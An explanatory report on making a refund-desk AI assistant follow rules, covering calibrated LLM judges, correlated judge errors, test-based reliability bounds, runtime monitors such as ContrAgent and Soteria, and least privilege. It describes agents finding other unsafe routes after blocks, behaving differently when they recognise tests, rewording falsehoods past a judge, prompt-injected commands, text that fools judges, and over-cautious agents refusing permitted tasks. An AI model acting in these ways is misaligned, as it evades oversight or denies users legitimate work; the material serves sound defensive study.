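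The shop needs more known violations if it wants a bound for whole sessions. For a session of five messages, the simplest method divides the tolerated rate by five, to 0.2 per cent per message, which requires 499 known violations. Ray shows that the shop can avoid this division by calibrating on complete sessions, provided that past and future sessions are also exchangeable.

Unlike a certificate for a proof, this one applies to no particular message. It doesn't even apply to the particular threshold that the shop ends up with, because the 1 per cent is an average over all the sets of violations that the shop might have collected. With 99 violations and no tied scores, the chance that the resulting threshold really misses more than 1 per cent is

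$$0.99^{99} \approx 0.37.$$

A shop that wants to be confident about its own threshold needs more violations than the minimum, or a stricter target.

Exchangeability is the harder condition to meet in practice. If the known violations come from complaints, they leave out the false reasons that customers believed, which may be the ones a judge also misses. If staff invent the examples, they will probably write falsehoods that are more obvious than the assistant's. A new model or product range can produce kinds of mistakes that the old collection doesn't contain. Deliberate manipulation also breaks the condition. In Ray's tests, a small addition to the text that judges read raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points, although the violations themselves were unchanged.

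### A comparison of 23 judges

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a test of whether agents can resist commands planted in the material they read. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant. The standard measure is the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen compliant item. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The 23 judges scored between 0.66 and 0.86, and larger models were not consistently better.

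When Ray set a target miss rate of 5 per cent, the rule blocked everything for all 23 judges. This reflects the amount of data more than the judges' quality, because each calibration used half of the 35 violations, fewer than the 19 needed for a 5 per cent bound. At a target of 10 per cent, the gate built on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed only 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate requests, so its miss rate alone would be a misleading measure of how well it works.

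The judges saw only the instructions, without the conversation or the tool call that would follow. Some planted goals look harmless unless one knows where they came from, and a panel of judges from seven companies agreed more with one another than with the official labels. The scores may therefore understate how well judges do with full context. The sample was too small to separate judges of similar quality, since a typical comparison could reliably detect only AUC differences of about 0.10 or more.

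AUC is of limited use to an operator because it averages over all thresholds, and the shop will use only one. A requirement such as "no more than 5 per cent misses at no more than 10 per cent false blocks" is a better basis for choosing. It should apply to the shop's own violations, because a judge's miss rate can differ widely between test sets. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, missed 15 per cent of the violations in Ray's set of 60 tool calls, with a false-block rate of 9 per cent. On the AgentDojo instructions, it missed 46 per cent with almost the same false-block rate.

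### What the agent does after a block

So far the judge has faced a fixed set of messages. In a live session, the assistant reads that its message was blocked and writes something else. Ray proves that an operator can't predict from scores on unblocked runs what the assistant will do then. Two agents can behave identically until they are blocked, after which one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Their records of unblocked runs would look the same, and so would any judge's performance on those records, but the second agent needs a gate that keeps blocking. The shop has to run the assistant with the gate in place to find out which kind it has.

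Ray did this with a small agent on AgentDojo, running 949 episodes with each gate and 949 without one. A strict gate reduced the episodes in which a planted command succeeded from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of all tool calls, and task completion fell from 25 to 18 per cent. In the office tasks, no planted command succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate lowered completion from 26 to 16 per cent. A more lenient gate blocked 12 per cent of calls and left 30 episodes with a successful attack, but the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

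Ray then ran 389 matched pairs of episodes with and without a gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, and 5 succeeded only when it was present. With the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. A block can evidently lead an agent to do something it would not otherwise have done, sometimes with a worse result. Dantas and colleagues describe a more extreme result from customer-service tasks, though they caution that it comes from a single study. Gates blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

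A gate can work better if it keeps a record of earlier blocks. In a small mathematical model of Ray's, when the gate blocks an agent's proposal, the agent makes a second one, which always gets the same low score. The second proposal is a violation 60 per cent of the time if the first score was high, and 2 per cent of the time if it was low. With the chance of an unsafe outcome held to 5 per cent, a gate that also uses the first score blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for one that uses only the current score and the step number. For R3, this suggests that the judge should be given the reasons it has already rejected in the session, because an assistant that retries after a failed check may be rewording the same falsehood.

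### Adding more judges

An obvious way to reduce misses is to add a second judge and block whatever either of them flags. If each misses 10 per cent of violations and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same violation only 1 per cent of the time. But if the second judge misses half of what the first one misses, the joint rate is 5 per cent. For two judges with the same miss rate $\beta$ whose misses have correlation $\rho$,

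$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta^2 + \rho\,\beta(1-\beta),$$

so a joint rate of 5 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. If the correlation is 1, the second judge catches nothing new. False blocks accumulate in the meantime. With 5 per cent each, the pair will block between 5 and 10 per cent of the true messages, depending on how much their errors overlap. In the worst case, the shop nearly or exactly doubles its false blocks and catches no additional violations.

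Language models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a shop that doesn't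 know the answers can't tell which model to believe.

To express what a panel is worth, researchers borrow a formula from survey statistics. A panel of $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\rho$ contains about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time.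 That is a respectable rate, but it falls far short of the near certainty that one would expect from nine independent votes. People disagreed about many of these questions too, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Still, Kohli found similar dependence in a task where judges pick the better of two answers.

Newer models still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. If the misses of the shop's two judges were equally correlated, about 6 per cent of false reasons would get past both judges, rather than the 1 per cent expected if their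 misses were independent.

Using judges from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, 0.40 between models from a single provider, and only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. However, small models also make more mistakes. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and reached 91.5 per cent accuracy by majority vote, while the three frontier models reached 93.3 per cent. On a second, safety-related set of answers, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was more accurate than they were. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn against using the effective number of judges to predict accuracy.

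Shared errors also distort comparisons. If ten judges each vote on 100 messages from a new version of the assistant, the shop has 100 observations, not 1,000. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, counting every vote separately made one system look significantly better, but counting each item once did not.

For R3, the most worrying overlap is between the judge and the assistant. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, weaker models scored too high because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the marking model's own errors. The effect was strongest between related models. If the assistant and its judge run on the same model, the judge is likely to accept the false reasons that the assistant most readily produces. A check using other evidence, such as a person phoning the warehouse, may add more assurance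 than a third model.

Engineers had the same debate about aircraft software. They proposed having separate teams write several versions of a program and choosing the output by vote, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that engineers cannot simply assume the versions fail independently, and that no practical experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates aircraft require.

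### What a clean test record proves

Instead of judging every message, the shop could test the assistant thoroughly and then trust it. Suppose it runs 300 test sessions, a person checks each one, and none contains a violation. If the assistant fails in a share $p$ of sessions, independently each time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ sessions is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is just over 95 per cent. A failure rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore have shown up with at least that probability, and the shop can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, the bound at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean sessions, so a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean sessions and a bound of 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000. The great advantage of these bounds is that they hold however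 the assistant works, but cleverer analysis of the same 300 results can't improve them.

A single violation in 300 sessions weakens the bound, and the shop can then claim only that the violation rate is below about 1.6 per cent. If it rewrites the instructions to prevent that violation, it has a different assistant with no test record.

The shop might save labour by having a judge check the test sessions and a person look only at what the judge flags. A judge that misses half of all false reasons at random would raise the bound from 1 to 2 per cent. But if the judge always accepts one kind of false reason, clean sessions give no evidence of how often that kind occurs, however many sessions there are.

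Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on what it is 1 per cent of. An agent that follows its rules at 99.9 per cent of steps sounds reliable, but the chance that it completes 1,000 steps without a violation is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Keeping 99 per cent of such runs clean would require a violation rate of no more than about one step in 100,000. This again assumes that the steps are independent. If violations cluster, perhaps because one misreading affects everything after it, more runs will be clean and the others will contain many violations. The shop can avoid this assumption by testing complete runs and counting each as one trial.

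### Succeeding every time

Agent benchmarks often report the share of tasks that an agent completes, averaged over one or several attempts. This average doesn't show whether the agent succeeds consistently. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, introduced *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. The similarly named *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works. The shop can't do that with replies to a customer, so pass^k is closer to what it needs.

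Two assistants with the same average can have very different scores:

| | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds 90% of the time at every task | 90% | 43% | almost 100% |
| Always succeeds at 90% of tasks, never at the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The second assistant is easier to manage, because the shop can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person. The first might fail at anything. To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task $n$ times, where $n$ is at least $k$, counts the successes $c$, and calculates

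$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. The tester then averages this over the tasks. One failure in ten runs gives 0.8 for $k = 2$ but only 0.2 for $k = 8$.

Repeating a task shows how consistently the assistant handles that task, but little about how it handles others. Running each of ten refund cases thirty times gives 300 trials, but they don't support the 1 per cent bound for customers in general, whose cases may be nothing like those ten.

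### Failures too rare to test for

The most critical systems would need an impractical number of trials. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't an excessive demand, since it still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of $10^{10}$ hours, more than a million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

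Fixing faults as they are found doesn't shorten the testing enough, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be removed first. In one military control system, the total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times the average, and each further gain in reliability took proportionally longer. Littlewood and Strigini also mention large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only a long period without failures can show that it hasn't. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that no method then available could validate such high reliability for complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical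 testing for its most critical class of software, though the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

A refund shop is in a much easier position because it may be satisfied with one false reason in 1,000 sessions, and it can run test sessions faster than customers arrive. Butler and Finelli grant that testers can verify even very low failure rates for a system that receives few inputs and processes them quickly. They add that testers must also check whether each answer was right, which may take much longer than producing it. A program can do that instantly for R1, but for R3 a person must judge each of the 3,000 sessions.

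### Tests and real use

All these bounds hold only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and that a product's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. An operating system that is dependable at one site can be troublesome at another. The shop's test customers may be more polite than real ones and have simpler orders.

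Testing a language model may itself change the model's behaviour, a problem that software rarely posed in 1993. Anything in the model's context can affect what it does, and a made-up name or an oddly tidy order history may indicate that no real customer is involved. The model might then follow the rules more carefully, as if somebody were checking, or less carefully, as if no real harm could result. This possible effect of testing was one of the uncertainties about the simulated security tests of GPT-6 Astra.

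Suppose the assistant recognises 80 per cent of the test sessions and never breaks a rule in those. Then only 60 of 300 clean sessions count as evidence about real use, and the bound rises from 1 to 5 per cent. If it recognises every test, the clean record provides no bound. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the shop doesn't know what share the assistant recognises. Asking the assistant doesn't solve this either, because its answer is another output of the system being tested.

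The shop can avoid much of this by checking real sessions instead of simulated ones. It picks 300 at random after they have closed and has a person examine them. The assistant can't treat the selected sessions differently because they have already ended, and random selection makes them representative of recent use. The audit also supplies false messages for calibrating the judge, and these are closer to exchangeable with future ones than any that staff could invent. However, the audit comes too late to help the customers in those 300 sessions, and its bound no longer applies once the shop switches to a new model or starts selling a different kind of product.

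## Which rules can be enforced without the agent's cooperation?

A gate can stop a breach before the money has gone, whereas an audit of closed sessions finds it afterwards. For some rules, a gate can prevent every breach, whatever the model writes. Computer scientists worked out which rules these are long before language models could call tools, because operating systems also have to run programs that nobody has inspected. The technique, called *runtime enforcement*, uses a monitor that follows a program step by step and intervenes when the next step would break a rule.

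### A monitor that can only stop the run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that receive each step a program is about to take and either let it happen or end the run. They can't look inside the program or predict its next steps. For R1, such a monitor only has to remember which refunds have an approval:

1. It starts with an empty list.
2. When the supervisor approves a refund, it adds that refund to the list.
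3. When the assistant is about to pay more than 200 euros, it looks for the refund on the list. If the refund isn't there, it ends the session.
4. It lets every other step happen.

Schneider shows that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes a single run, so it must be possible to tell from that run alone whether the program complied. Such a monitor cannot enforce a rule like "The assistant turns down men and women equally often", because no single session satisfies or violates it.

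The monitor also doesn't know the future. Suppose the events so far, $\tau$, break the rule, but some continuation would put things right. The program might go no further, so the monitor has to step in, and it may then end a run that would have turned out well. To avoid this, the rule must be one where a breach is final. Writing $P(\tau)$ for "the run $\tau$ complies",

$$\neg P(\tau) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg P(\tau\sigma) \quad \text{for every continuation } \sigma.$$

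Finally, the monitor can only reject a run after a finite number of steps, so every run that breaks the rule must already have broken it at some step $i$:

$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg P(\sigma_1 \dots \sigma_i) \quad \text{for some } i.$$

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

Schneider's example of a duty comes from electronic commerce. Once a customer has paid, Schneider's monitor stops the seller from doing anything except providing the service. But the seller can still do nothing, and the monitor cannot force it to provide the service.

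Prohibitions are easy to combine, because monitors running side by side enforce all their rules together. A monitor for a stricter rule also enforces every weaker rule that follows from it. In the extreme case, a monitor that blocks all payments enforces R1 perfectly. Perfect enforcement is therefore of little use unless the monitor also does not interfere with compliant runs.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor receives every relevant step and the program can't tamper with the monitor. If the assistant can also issue gift vouchers, a monitor on the payment tool doesn't enforce a limit on what the shop gives away. Schneider warns that some ways of performing an action may be buried deep in a system, and someone has to find them all.

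### Holding actions back and adding new ones

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes a more powerful monitor, which can hold back an action without ending the run and insert actions of its own. The monitor must be *sound*, meaning whatever reaches the outside world obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning it preserves the effect of any run that already complies.

If delays don't matter, a monitor with both powers can enforce any rule on finite runs, as long as a program can test whether a run complies. The monitor holds back the program's actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them together. In the paper's example, customers at a market can take apples and pay for them in either order. If a customer takes apples first, the monitor holds back that action until the customer pays, then lets both happen. If the customer never pays, the monitor never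 lets the apples leave.

This only prevents half-finished transactions and doesn't ensure that duties are carried out. A monitor can't release a payment that the assistant never requested, and it can't withhold the approval that creates the duty in R2, because that approval comes from the supervisor.

The delay is also a problem. Ligatti and colleagues note that interactive programs often need the result of one action before they can choose the next, and an agent loop works the same way. If the gate held back an order look-up, the assistant would wait for data that never came. For a payment, the gate could reply that the request was queued, but the assistant would then have to write to the customer without knowing whether the money had gone out.

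Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor that can do more than stop a run can still enforce only the safety properties that a stop-only monitor can, if it must pass on each action of a compliant run unchanged before it considers the next. The one exception is when somebody knows in advance that the program can produce only certain runs. For example, if every program in a system closes its files before it exits, the monitor can safely let a program open one.

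To insert an action, a monitor also needs the means to carry it out, such as any password or key the action requires.

### What the environment can see, prevent and cause

Even some safety properties are unenforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A rule is enforceable only if the monitor can prevent the step that completes a violation. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failed attempt, because it can refuse logins until that time has passed. But it can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. If the delivery hasn't happened by the last permitted moment, the next tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent that tick.

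Schneider had already noticed this problem with deadlines measured in seconds. He pointed out that a deadline measured in program steps avoids it, because stopping the program also stops the count.

A program can also carry out some actions itself. These *causable* actions matter a great deal for duties. At the refund desk, the possibilities look like this:

| Event | Can the program prevent it? | Can the program cause it? |
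| --- | --- | --- |
| A refund goes out | Yes, at the payment tool | Yes, if it has its own access to the payment service |
| The supervisor approves a refund | No | No |
| The customer leaves the chat | No | No |
| A deadline passes | No | No |
| The customer receives a reason | Yes, by blocking the message | Yes, but only a reason it can take from the order record |

If only the program can close a session, the gate can keep open any session with an approved refund outstanding. This enforces R2 only by postponing the deadline, and the customer may wait indefinitely for an assistant that doesn't pay. If a session also closes when the customer leaves or the server times out, the gate can't hold it open, and R2 is as unenforceable as the rule about deliveries.

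Both problems go away if the program can pay refunds itself. Before a session closes, and well before any timeout, it pays any approved refund that is still unpaid. It should first block the assistant from issuing the same refund, or the customer may get two. The refund goes out even if the assistant has refused, misread the order or produced nonsense. This still assumes that the payment service works and that the program starts early enough. If the customer can end the session at any moment, the program has to pay as soon as the approval arrives.

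The shop worded R2 as a duty of the assistant, and the program cannot make the assistant pay. The program does ensure that the customer gets the money, which is the purpose of the rule. That is enough for a shop that cares only about the money, but it would be wrong to count such a session as one in which the assistant complied.

### Gates for actions that can't be undone

Ray adapts this theory to agents whose tool calls are irreversible. His gate receives each proposed call, the history of calls that took effect, and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an approval is on record. It must immediately allow, block or replace the call. It must also be sound and transparent for every possible sequence of proposals, including those from an agent trying to break the rule.

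Ray proves that, for a rule that permits at least one run, such a gate exists if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which histories comply. If both conditions hold, the gate can block exactly those calls that would turn a compliant history into a breach. If the rule isn't a safety property, some run breaks it even though, after each step, the run could still have complied. Transparency requires the gate to allow every one of those steps, so it allows the violation.

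The theorem assumes that the answers to the yes-or-no questions are correct and that a blocked call has no effect. Real blocks take time and influence what the agent tries next. These effects don't weaken the guarantee against breaches, which holds whatever the agent proposes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish its task.

Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The agent may never confirm a payment that the gate allows, but blocking the payment interferes with an agent that was about to confirm it. Replacing the call with a different one doesn't help. Ligatti and colleagues' monitor could hold the payment back until the confirmation appears, but at the refund desk the customer might then read a confirmation of a payment that the bank later rejects.

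The example is unenforceable partly because Ray's gate acts only when the agent proposes something. The shop could require the payment call to include the confirmation text, and have the program send it instead of the agent once the payment has gone through. The gate can then enforce a prohibition on making a payment without a confirmation ready to send.

R1 satisfies the theorem's conditions. It is a safety property, the question can be answered exactly from the approval record, and the gate needs only a list. It is unclear whether the limit applies to each payment or each order, but the gate can enforce either. One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on the total transferred to any one recipient, which requires keeping one running total per recipient. With a running total per order, the gate would stop an assistant from paying 350 euros in smaller amounts.

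Checking R3 requires a judge. The gate then blocks every message the judge rejects. How close this comes to enforcing R3 depends entirely on the judge's miss rate. Allowing only reasons from a checkable list would enforce R3 in full, but the gate would no longer be transparent, because it would also block true reasons that need judgement.

### A contract for one refund

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present ContrAgent, which turns such rules into monitors for language-model agents. Two of the three are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, a company whose runtime software was the starting point for ContrAgent's code.

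A contract in ContrAgent consists of an *assumption* about the environment and a *guarantee* that the agent must keep as long as the assumption holds. Consider a contract for a single refund of 350 euros. Let $a$ mean that the supervisor's approval arrives, $p$ that the assistant calls the payment tool, and $f$ that the approval service reports a fault. In temporal logic, $\mathsf{G}$ means "always", $\mathsf{F}$ "now or later" and $\mathsf{U}$ "until". The shop could write:

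$$\text{Assumption: } \mathsf{G}\,\neg f$$

$$\text{Guarantee: } \big((\neg p \;\mathsf{U}\; a) \lor \mathsf{G}\,\neg p\big) \;\land\; \mathsf{G}\,(a \to \mathsf{F}\,p)$$

The assumption is that the approval service never fails. The guarantee combines R1, that no payment is made until an approval arrives, with the duty in R2, that every approval leads to a payment.

ContrAgent translates each formula into an automaton, a small machine that is always in one of a few states. The automaton for the guarantee has four:

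| State | If an approval arrives | If the assistant calls the payment tool | If anything else happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No approval yet (start) | Payment owed | Broken | No change |
| Payment owed | No change | Settled | No change |
| Settled | Payment owed | No change | No change |
| Broken | No change | No change | No change |

At each step, the contract has one of three verdicts. It is FAIL if the assistant has broken the guarantee beyond repair, and IDLE if the environment has broken the assumption. Otherwise it is ACTIVE, which includes the case where a duty is still pending. A session might go like this:

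| Step | State | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant looks up the order | No approval yet | ACTIVE |
| It proposes to pay 350 euros | Would become Broken | FAIL, so the monitor blocks the call and the state stays as it was |
| It asks the supervisor, who approves | Payment owed | ACTIVE |
| It tells the customer that the money is on its way | Payment owed | ACTIVE |
| The session ends | Payment owed | FAIL |

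The monitor prevents the first failure but can only report the second, because the assistant could still have paid up to the last moment. ContrAgent reminds the agent of its pending duties when the session is about to end. If a duty must be the agent's next action, ContrAgent also rejects every other action. Both measures make payment more likely, but neither can make the assistant pay.

The worked contract has two weaknesses. First, it permits a second payment of the same refund, so it needs a limit on the number of payment calls, which ContrAgent can express. Second, its assumption covers too much. After a fault in the approval service, the contract is IDLE, so an unapproved payment would no longer count as the assistant's violation. The shop should put R1 in a separate contract with no assumption, as Xiao and colleagues do in their own refund example, and attach the assumption only to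 the duty.

Rules can also conflict. A duty can conflict with a prohibition, though two prohibitions never conflict, because an assistant that does nothing obeys both. ContrAgent checks whether at least one session could satisfy all the contracts and reports the smallest groups of contracts that can't be satisfied together. This check would miss a conflict between R2 and a ban on payments after six o'clock, because the two conflict only when an approval arrives late, and a session without any approvals satisfies both.

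A typing error can leave a rule that never applies, so it would also be useful to check whether a set of rules ever forbids anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. If the counters only go up and each is compared with a fixed limit, a program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time. Spending caps and totals per order are of this simpler kind.

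### Verifying a plan before it runs

Since a gate can't supply a missing action, He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, check for missing actions before the agent starts. One of the four, Ankush Desai, works at Snowflake, a data company. In their system, Soteria, a language model first writes a plan in a restricted programming language. The plan is a branching chart of tool calls, with conditions that determine which branch comes next. Before any tool runs, an automatic verifier confirms that:

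1. Every call meets the requirements of its tool.
2. The plan never reaches a point where no step is possible.
3. Every path through the plan obeys all the rules.

Plans can't contain loops, which keeps the number of paths finite. If a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times in the experiments. If none of the attempts passes, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.

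The third check covers duties as well as prohibitions. If the refund assistant's plan had a branch that went straight from an approval to closing the session, the verifier would reject it. In one test by He and colleagues, an agent that writes a file must read it back afterwards. A gate can't enforce this duty, but the verifier can confirm that every successful path through the plan includes reading the file back.

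This resembles the exception that Ligatti and colleagues found, where somebody already knows which runs are possible. But the plan limits the possible runs only if something makes the agent follow it, and in Soteria the executor is another language model. It receives the plan as a chart of the remaining steps and may choose different ones. A monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and Soteria checks for unfulfilled duties at the end. A strict mode also blocks every call that isn't in the plan at that point. Even then, an executor that stops early leaves the refund unpaid. The shop could prevent this by having an ordinary program carry out the verified plan, which would make the payment an action that the environment causes.

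Results from He and colleagues show how much depends on the executor. They gave agents 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench and added Soteria's parts one at a time. With GPT-5.4-mini, 74 per cent of runs had no violations when the agent had an unverified plan, and 80 per cent when it had a verified one. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 54 and 58 per cent. Bad plans can't explain most of the remaining violations, at least for GPT-5.4-mini, since 65 of 68 plans passed verification in the full system. Violations disappeared only when the researchers added the monitor.

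### Gains and losses in finished tasks

He and colleagues compared the full Soteria system with agents that had the same tools and written policies but no gate. They used the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a test with long sequences of tool calls. Each cell gives three percentages: tasks the ungated agents completed, tasks they completed without a violation, and tasks completed with Soteria.

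| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48 / 34 / 60 | 27 / 20 / 35 | 12 / 2 / 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52 / 28 / 62 | 38 / 34 / 46 | 14 / 2 / 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58 / 30 / 70 | 39 / 32 / 56 | 16 / 5 / 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 / 52 / 88 | 54 / 46 / 90 | 30 / 12 / 19 |

On the customer-service tasks, Soteria raised completion for every model, even when agents without a gate weren't penalized for violations. Blocking alone wouldn't normally raise completion, so the guidance from the plan probably helped. On Toolathlon, Soteria improved completion only if runs that broke a rule are excluded. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 tasks without a gate and 8 with Soteria, but 8 of the 13 runs without a gate broke a rule.

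The experimenters found no violations in Soteria's runs, but this is not very surprising because they counted violations with the same specifications that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some specifications and added missing ones while auditing the results, which is reasonable for building a good rule set but makes the test less independent. Soteria raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from 32 cents to about 80, because it makes a new plan after each message from the customer. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, it cost less than half as much as running without a gate.

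Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields. The operating procedure permits some tasks and forbids others, so the agent should complete the permitted tasks and be stopped from completing the rest. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per field.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
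| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt made the agent safer but also too cautious. It completed only 18 per cent of permitted tasks with ten or more constraints. ContrAgent adds nothing to the prompt, so the agent could go ahead freely and learn of a rule when it ran into one. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the procedure in the prompt stopped 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, down from 94. ContrAgent still stopped 98 per cent, as one would expect from a check that doesn't rely on the agent. Completing permitted tasks does rely on the agent, and the completion rate fell to 68 per cent.

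A similar limit appeared with the stronger model. In the healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90 to 83 per cent because the agent did not try again after receiving a message that its call was blocked, although it was free to do so.

These results are much better than those of Ray's strict gate or the gates in the study that Dantas and colleagues describe, probably because ContrAgent blocked fewer permitted calls and left the agent stuck less often. SOPBench's rules are exact, so a gate that enforces them seldom stops a permitted call, and ContrAgent's message can name the step the agent has to do first. The judge in the same test had neither advantage. The airline gate that Zhang and colleagues built also used exact rules, and it too raised one model's task completion.

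A gate can still enforce only the rules that somebody has written down. Xiao and colleagues ran the SOPBench contracts over 5,435 recorded runs known to be unsafe and caught about 75 per cent of them. They attribute the rest almost entirely to gaps in the contracts, because correcting the most influential test the contracts used would have raised the figure by only 0.3 percentage points.

An agent can also do harm without using a tool. In recorded runs of 22 models on AgentDojo, ContrAgent would have reduced the share of planted commands that succeeded from 18 to 5 per cent. In 82 per cent of the attacks it missed, the agent made no harmful tool call. Some of these attacks only diverted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the text of its reply. The refund assistant would also break R3 in the text of its reply.

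## What can be assured by limiting what the agent is able to do?

The shop can also leave out a tool that could do harm, rather than use a gate to check each call to it. An assistant with no way to move money can't break R1, whether it misreads an order, follows a planted instruction or decides that the rule doesn't apply. This holds however well or badly the model follows instructions, but the shop needs to make sure that the assistant really can't move money by any route, and something else has to make the payments.

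### Least privilege

Engineers developed this approach for computers that many people shared. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight design principles for such systems. Under *least privilege*, every program and user works with only the privileges the job requires. The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. This suits agents well because the operator doesn't have to work out whether a harmful act came from a mistake, manipulation or something like intent.

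The refund assistant needs to read the current customer's order, write to that customer and ask for a refund. It doesn't need other customers' orders, the approval record or the bank account.

*Fail-safe defaults*, another of the eight principles, means listing what is permitted and forbidding everything else. Suppose the shop forgets about gift vouchers when it sets up the assistant. If it listed only the forbidden tools, the assistant can issue vouchers, and nobody may notice for months. If it listed the permitted tools instead, the assistant can't issue vouchers, and the shop finds out as soon as a customer who was due one complains.

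Programs prove their authority with a *credential*, such as a secret key. One key to the whole order system would be convenient for the assistant's tools, but a narrower credential would only let them read order 48213 and file requests on it, and would expire after an hour. The surrounding program can attach the credential to each call, so the model never sees it and can't repeat it in a message. If it leaks anyway, whoever finds it can misuse only that order, for at most an hour. The shop may also want to withdraw a credential early, but Saltzer and Schroeder warn that sudden withdrawal can severely disrupt work in progress.

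What the assistant can do depends on the permissions it could gain as well as those it has now. Saltzer and Schroeder consider whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file. To answer this, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, can change the list of people with access, can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, an assistant with no payment tool may be able to add one if it has permission to edit its own configuration.

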